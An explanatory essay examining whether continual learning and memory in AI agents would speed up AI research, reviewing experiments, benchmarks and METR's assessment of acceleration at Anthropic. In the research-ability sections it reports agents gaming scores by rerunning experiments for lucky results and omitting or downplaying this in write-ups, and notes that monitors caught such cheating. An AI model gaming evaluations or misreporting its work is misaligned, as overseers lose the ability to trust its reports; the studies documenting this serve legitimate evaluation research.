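Most of the largest gains came from producing a first working solution sooner. With memory, Kimi K3 produced one about nine minutes earlier. A solution worth 70 points that arrives nine minutes earlier adds 9/30 × 70 = 21 points, which is about Kimi K3's whole gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of an earlier and better first solution, no agent kept an advantage from memory. Memory had helped the agents set up their work, but it hadn't made them better at improving a solution afterwards.

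The smaller gains are uncertain because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the test three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its speed gains varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain.

A fixed saving of nine minutes would be 30% of a half-hour project but only 1.5% of a ten-hour one. But longer projects might also leave more to reuse. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, doubling the time from 30 to 60 minutes increased memory's benefit to the first solution, but its benefit to the final answer shrank. On the artificial problems, memory also tended to help more on later tasks than on the first, so experience seemed to build up. Each series had only five tasks, which is too few to tell how long that would continue.

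Qin and colleagues then replaced the agents' full history with short written lessons from earlier experiments. Some agents received lessons from related problems, and others from an unrelated series. Relevant lessons improved the first solution for three of the four models, but those three then took longer to find good answers than they did with irrelevant lessons. The effects on final answers were small or negative. In one case, very specific advice kept Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model. The lessons changed what the agents tried, but the agents didn't check carefully enough whether the advice still applied.

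In terms of the growth models, this looks more like a one-time gain on each project than a research process that keeps speeding up. The evidence is early and comes from small problems, and the agents could learn only through their context and files.

### Putting lessons into the weights

Other researchers want to change the model itself. An early example is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built at MIT in 2025. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of facts that follow from it. Brief training on that material updates the model's weights. The researchers then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and use reinforcement learning to reward study material that led to better answers.

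This raised accuracy from about 33% to 47%, slightly more than study material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The method was slow, because each piece of study material took 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test. It also needed questions with known answers to guide the learning. SEAL showed that a model can help to teach itself, but not that it can do so for months, because the model forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

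Google researchers have tried to reduce the forgetting by changing how the model is built. In their Nested Learning design, some layers change quickly to take in new information, while others change slowly to protect what the model already knows. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model of this kind, beat standard designs on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, and Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, presented in October 2026, Ali Behrouz (Nested Learning's lead author) and Vahab Mirrokni add a sleep phase to continual learning. They aim to let a language model absorb new facts and reason better while forgetting less.

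In June 2026 Patel described another way to consolidate lessons between sessions, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. It is called on-policy self-distillation. Suppose the invoice agent has spent a week with the clerk and has the whole week in its context. That version becomes the teacher, and the same model without the week's context becomes the student. The student works on a freight bill, and at each word the training process compares its predictions with those the teacher would make at that point. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer:

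training loss = sum, over each word, of the gap between the student's prediction and the teacher's

After enough practice, the student should handle freight bills as if it remembered the week, without rereading the transcript. Patel sees two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning: the student gets feedback on every word instead of a single reward at the end, and the method doesn't need an outside grader. The method also avoids making the student memorise the transcript, most of which isn't worth keeping.

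The lack of a grader is also a risk, because if the agent misunderstood the clerk, the method would copy the misunderstanding into the weights. There is also a technical problem. Once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer builds on something the teacher would never have written, so the teacher's predictions become less useful. Patel thinks developers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the rest of the answer.

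Even a model that never forgot anything could lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on one task after another gradually get worse at learning new ones. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish a new pair of image types. The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler kind of network.

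Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each of the network's units contributes and regularly resets a very small share of the least useful ones to random values, so the network has fresh units to learn with. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks, with little extra computation. But the method doesn't by itself preserve old skills. The experiments also used small networks, so it is unclear how much the problem would limit a large language model that learns from real work.

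### Would longer contexts be enough?

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Models already learn quickly within a session, which is one reason for optimism. If a context window could hold six months of work, an agent might become as useful as an employee with six months' experience without any change to its weights.

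Patel takes this argument seriously but thinks lessons must eventually go into the weights. As a model reads, it stores a working record of the text. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this record grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, so a session of a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. The model's weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, 35 million times less than the working record holds per token. Newer designs can shrink the record, but Patel thinks compression is also useful in itself, because people learn by keeping a few important ideas and not every detail.

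Patel also objects that companies are wasting valuable experience. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users. The model learns almost nothing from this work, even though this is when it is used in real organisations and makes the mistakes that matter there.

Learning through the weights usually takes far more examples than learning in context. Cursor's autocomplete model draws on more than 400 million requests a day to learn one narrow skill, and a single company's invoices would provide far less data. Patel hopes that self-distillation, or practice in simulations that the model builds for itself, could make up for the shortage. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that recent research has brought learning through the weights closer than people assume.

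The experiments partly support both sides. Complete transcripts work surprisingly well, and newer models take better notes, as we'd expect if Amodei is right. But transcripts keep growing, and the models' trouble with notes shows that they are bad at choosing what to keep when space runs out. Changing the weights wouldn't remove that problem, since someone or something still has to decide which lessons the training should preserve. None of the comparisons above tests a leading model that updates its weights against the same model with a transcript, so they don't show which approach is better.

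Changing the weights also makes safety testing harder. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that earlier tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release. Developers would have to test it repeatedly, which could slow the weekly or daily updates that a rapid takeoff might depend on.

### From short tests to a real job

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the lessons from that week into the base model, and every user would benefit. But a thumbs up doesn't show which of the week's decisions were good. An agent could succeed despite a serious mistake, and training could then pass that mistake on to every user.

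No current experiment follows an agent through months of a real job, where it would have to face the consequences of mistakes like that. The series in *Continual Learning Bench* have tens of tasks each, and Asawa and colleagues note that longer ones would cost more and be harder to check. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing and training agents over many sessions, covers days or weeks of simulated time. A simulated week can test whether an agent finds an old note, but it can't easily reproduce a supplier who disputes a bill four months later, or colleagues who change how they work because the agent is there.

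The tests also mainly measure what one agent learns from its own tasks. Patel's argument for a takeoff depends on combining the lessons of thousands of copies in different jobs, and the harm that Cheng and colleagues found within a single memory suggests this could be difficult. An agent that confused its lessons about different kinds of code repair would have many more lessons to confuse if it also received them from hospitals, law firms and freight companies.

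## Experiments on research ability and world modelling

The memory experiments don't show how good agents are at the other things a takeoff would need. In 2026 several groups tested two of these, doing original research and predicting what will happen in unfamiliar surroundings. Some of the tests also show how much an agent would gain from better memory, because the researchers gave it the knowledge a perfect memory would have supplied, or stopped it from losing what it had already worked out.

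### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on whether agents could match SDPO, a training method that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method is related to the self-distillation that Patel hopes will move an agent's lessons into its weights, so agents that could find such methods might help solve agent memory.

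Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to think of a new way to train a model further after its main training, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with SDPO's:

share of the human gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

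Epoch AI put GPT-5.6 Sol's result at 15%, after correcting for a method that made training much slower and for gains that came from tricks outside the task. Without those corrections, the figure would be a generous 35%. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out. An agent that saved a write-up like this in its memory would later treat a useless method as a success.

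Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

This is close to a direct test of recall. These models had the answer but still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had. Better notes would not have fixed that, though learning in the strong sense might have, since people get better at difficult methods by trying them many times. The test covers only one project, so it can't show whether agents would improve the same way.

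### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and GPUs for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded it.

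They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with. They dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget.

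Lost information explains little of this. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents had access to these objections and responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Only one of the five kinds of failure that Kirgis and colleagues identify clearly involves memory. The agents lost track of instructions such as the page limit when the software summarised older parts of the session to save space.

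Some further evidence comes from a software fault that forced the agents to restart their sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other, and they lost context each time. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of mistakes. But the run with more restarts got the lower score, and two runs are too few to tell whether the restarts mattered.

They also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of two earlier pilot runs and had it rewrite the agents' set-up to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 put too much weight on a single example and changed rules throughout the set-up without solving the main problems. This matters for the memory argument because Fable 5 had a complete record of what went wrong and still drew poor lessons from it.

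The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The paper also discloses that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced most of the same failures. That agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

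Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have held Fable 5 back in Epoch AI's test.

### Problems with a score

Agents do much better when they can quickly measure whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with prompts designed to bypass safety training. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the score and tried again.

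For each fault, Chen and colleagues tested a method on three to five benchmarks. On each one, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that brought no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

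Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150. If random variation typically moves a score by two points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it was. Still, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When a trial takes half an hour, an agent apparently doesn't need much judgement about where to begin.

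Each attempt was a new session, and the agent relied on a file for its memory of what it had tried. The five agents also posted their results and code in a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a test on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review that other agents had prepared at the start lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. These are single runs, so luck may explain part of the difference, but they suggest that copies of a model can help each other by sharing what they learn. The agents were all working on the same fault, which makes sharing easier than it would be between agents at a hospital and a freight company.

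Another experiment came closer to self-improvement. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's score on a behavioural test to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of that training.

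Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated here too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. The researchers could catch and exclude these attempts because the experiment had fixed benchmarks and a monitor that read the agents' work.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training tools, saw a similar pattern when agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, partly because they chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more carefully. But no agent invented a fundamentally new method.

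So agents can already speed up research that aims to improve a metric, as long as each attempt is short. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on fixing faults that appear only when a model works for days, because an agent can't try hundreds of ideas if each test takes that long. Better memory would help the agent learn more from each test, but the test would still take days.

### Choosing between research proposals

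*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement separately from the rest of research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

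The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the human researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are strong at other work.

A gap of 17 points matters more when an agent has to make many choices. Suppose it has eight proposals and finds the best through a knockout tournament, comparing them two at a time. The best proposal has to win three comparisons:

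at 60% accuracy: 0.6³ ≈ 0.22

at 77% accuracy: 0.77³ ≈ 0.46

A random choice would find the best proposal one time in eight, or 0.125. The agent does better but picks it less than half as often as a researcher would. This comparison treats agreement with the researchers as accuracy, which is generous because nobody tested the proposals. The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only about 53% of the time before their discussions.

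There are signs that models could improve quickly. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

A memory file of the researchers' past choices might teach a model their preferences. Learning which projects succeed would take longer, because an agent would have to see the results of many projects, and research projects often take months. Chen and colleagues' agents got a result every half hour, which is one reason a simple memory file was useful to them.

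All these results could soon go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the testing organisation METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But the newest models still have gaps in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Employees learn over months how their organisation wants things done, so memory might help more with office work than in the invention test.

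### How to test a world model

The most direct test of a world model is to compare its predictions with what happens next. Researchers can also put an agent in an unfamiliar game, where it has to work out the rules before it can plan, or give it control of a body, where a bad prediction may make it drop a box. These tests are less direct, because an agent can sometimes succeed by trial and error without understanding much.

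Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, built a system that checks its predictions as it goes. It comes from New York University, and LeCun is one of its designers. In one task, it has to push a block into a target position. It first predicts the effects of many possible movements and chooses a sequence that should reach the target. Then it makes the first movement, compares the result with its prediction, adjusts its weights slightly and plans again. Each adjustment reduces this quantity:

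prediction error = average, over the last five movements, of the gap between the predicted and observed result

The system compares compact summaries of the images instead of every pixel and changes only a small part of the network, so the adjustment takes very little time. When Wang and colleagues tested it with block shapes it had never seen, it succeeded nearly twice as often as the same model with fixed weights.

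The system does not keep what it learns. Every attempt starts from the same original model, so the system has to adapt to a square block again each time it meets one. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up an object lighter than it expected. With lasting memory, the robot would be ready for that object the next day. But a system that kept every adjustment could gradually lose its older skills, and starting from the original model each time avoids that risk.

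Memory wouldn't fix all of the system's errors. It improved only a little when Wang and colleagues turned the block or the target red, probably because it had learned to tell them apart by colour. The researchers suggest more varied training to address this. The system's pictures of what would happen next also stayed close to what it had already learned, and sometimes showed a new shape as a familiar one even while its planning improved.

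### Unfamiliar games

The clearest evidence that memory matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so it can't do well just by trying everything.

The models of spring 2026 did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model noticed what an action did but fit it into a mistaken picture of the game.

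Some of the trouble came from the software around the models. It threw away a model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game grew too long, it dropped the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again before each move, using only a list of past moves and some brief notes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives the scores.

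| Model | Games | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better when it thought longer before each move if its earlier reasoning was discarded, but thinking longer made little difference if that reasoning was kept. The extra thinking apparently made up for the lost memory, though poorly. At maximum effort, the agent that kept its reasoning also cost a third less to run than the one that didn't. It needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

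Memory was therefore most of what GPT-6 Astra lacked in these games. The same kind of help also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but only to 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but it fits the weakest-link calculation, in which memory helps an agent more when its other abilities are already good.

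Other developers compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models by adding checks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system from July 2026 that scored 100% on the public games before GPT-6 Astra came out. Tycho keeps one continuous conversation for each game and can write its theory of the game as a program, which it tries to prove wrong before using it to plan. It therefore combines memory with a world model and a form of self-assessment. But developers can study the public games in advance, so a perfect score on them is less impressive than one on hidden games.

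The memory in these tests lasts for one game, so an agent can use what it learned on the first level when it reaches the sixth, but it doesn't become better at the next game. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A supplier who changes prices after a dispute is harder to predict than a puzzle in which the same move always has the same effect.

*Earthborne Rangers*, the board game in Epoch AI's learning test, is longer and more complicated. In July 2026, Epoch AI's researchers approximated a perfect memory of the game by giving agents a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). With this guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives and stayed far below the expert's 20. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

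Much of the remaining problem was poor play from turn to turn. Damage in this game uses up a player's cards, which shortens the time left to play. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and random play lost 3.5. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, much as the agents with research questions had settled too early on one approach.

Newer models have overcome a good part of this. Since GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen frontier models score above the median human player on average and occasionally match the best. The models improved at the game and at learning from their notes during the same few months, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to the higher scores.

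### Controlling a body

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Success in such tasks can be strong or weak evidence about a language model's world model, depending on what the language model has to do.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several bodies, including a real four-legged robot, and varied the kind of control from direct motor commands to more general instructions. A model that commands each motor has to predict far more about the body than one that can tell the robot to walk to a table and leave the balancing to other software.

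Memory seems likely to help with physical tasks, since a robot gets quick feedback and often repeats the same movement. But a robot that remembers dropping a box also has to work out whether its grip, its speed or the weight of the box caused the drop.

### Which abilities lag behind?

The table collects these results. Its last column is a judgement based on what happened when agents had the relevant information and when they lost it.

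| Ability | Best evidence | Present level | Likely help from better memory (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | Two open-ended research projects | Agents did all of it without help | Small: already strong, though agents could start faster |
| Improving a measurable result | Ten faults in small models | Beat researchers' one-attempt ideas | Moderate: shared results seemed to help |
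| Inventing a new method | Matching an unseen human invention | At best 15% of the human gain | Small: models that knew the method still fell short |
| Research judgement | 92 pairs of proposals | 60% for the best model, against 77% for people | Uncertain: depends on seeing how projects turn out |
| Self-assessment | Agents' reports and responses to reviews | Often notice faults but fail to act on them, and sometimes hide them | Small: the agents already had the information |
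| Modelling a simple game | ARC-AGI-3 | Fewer actions than the typical person | Large, for a capable model |
| Modelling a complicated game | *Earthborne Rangers* | Above the median person on average | Moderate: newer models learn from their notes |
| Adapting to a changed physical task | The New York University system | Nearly twice the success with new shapes | Moderate: would avoid relearning |

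Agents are better at engineering and at modelling simple games than they are at memory. They seem weaker still at invention, research judgement and honest self-assessment, the abilities that a takeoff driven by AI research would need most. These results suggest that if developers solved memory tomorrow only in the weak sense, agents would become better at long, well-defined tasks but would still choose poor research projects.

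Strong memory could change more than the table suggests, because people develop research judgement largely by watching projects succeed and fail. A fair test would give an agent twenty research projects, with an expert's verdict after each, and compare it with a copy that forgot every verdict. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each had one project, which experts graded only after it was finished, so the agents could not apply the feedback to later work.

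## The record of earlier advances and of AI-assisted research

The experiments cover a few tasks over a few days. The history of AI covers a longer period, in which developers have closed other gaps that people thought were decisive. Agents have also worked in the leading laboratories long enough to affect the pace of research there.

### Two abilities that once seemed to be missing

GPT-3 showed in 2020 how well a model could learn from examples in its prompt. Before then, a developer who wanted a program to sort customer complaints usually had to train it on thousands of sorted ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Patel recalled that learning from examples in a prompt and reasoning had each looked like enough for human-level AI. Each turned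 out to be very useful but not enough to reach that level.

The best-known measure of progress over this whole period comes from METR, which pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person.

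METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-3 didn't visibly change this trend, but METR has figures for only three models from before GPT-4, so this is weak evidence.

The arrival of reasoning models coincided with a clearer change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for its original 170 tasks and for a later set of 228. The last column converts these doubling times into yearly growth.

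| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, later tasks | Yearly growth, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17-fold |

On the later tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five. The rate of progress depends on the choice of tasks, but it increased on both sets. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

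So one advance can apparently steepen the trend, although the dates don't fit perfectly. The essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, months before o1-preview came out. Companies were also buying more chips, building better tools for their models and concentrating on coding, which makes up much of METR's test. In its paper, METR attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

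The essay also expects the faster pace to be temporary. Reinforcement learning used so little computing at first that companies could multiply it cheaply, but they can't keep doing that once it takes up a large part of their budgets. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven:

24 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 6.9 doublings, compared with 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 on the old trend

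The extra doublings make the horizon roughly ten times as long as it would have been, which puts AI two years ahead of the old trend. This is a one-time gain, but for two years it looks like a lasting change in the rate of growth. Better memory could produce the same pattern.

By late 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared, but METR's tasks had become too easy to show it reliably. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

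None of this measures memory in the strong sense. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times know no more about them beforehand than the agents do. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the project would be faster. A model could reach a one-month horizon and still be unable to improve over six months in a job. But longer tasks do require an agent to keep track of its own work. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

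### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

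The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
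| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, or 1.9 times the old pace. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The result is lower when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

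A faster pace is hard to distinguish from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one big leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. A year at 1.9 times that pace brings 0.9 years of extra progress, the same as one leap worth about eleven months. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the single leap. They certainly make it less plausible, but confirming that the rate itself has changed would take more than one year of data.

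METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Outsiders can't check these findings because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. It also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this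 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some limits, such as a shortage of computing power for large experiments, might not matter much until agents do far more of the work.

The company's own estimates were similar. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

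In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and such surveys are hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. The later study suggests that this was a serious omission.

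### What the companies report

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to the company. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" a task means Claude can do most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. If 26% is the share of the total work, Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this could speed up research. Suppose Claude's part took no time at all and everything else took as long as before:

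1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

That is well short of 1.9. So if AI did cause most of the acceleration, much of that effect must have come from helping people with work they still lead, or from doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

Anthropic's figures for coding are more dramatic. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another internal test measures how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains don't translate directly into faster research. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

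OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that they are writing code faster and running more experiments. By its own measurements, the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than coding speed and the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

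OpenAI's agents performed unevenly in its November figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An "intern" that can sometimes do several days' work therefore still fails at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Heavy use is also expensive, with some researchers spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

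### Could research speed up without strong memory?

Research sped up before anyone had built an agent that learns on the job as people do. The speed-up therefore began without strong memory, which counts against any version of the memory argument in which everything has to wait for continual learning.

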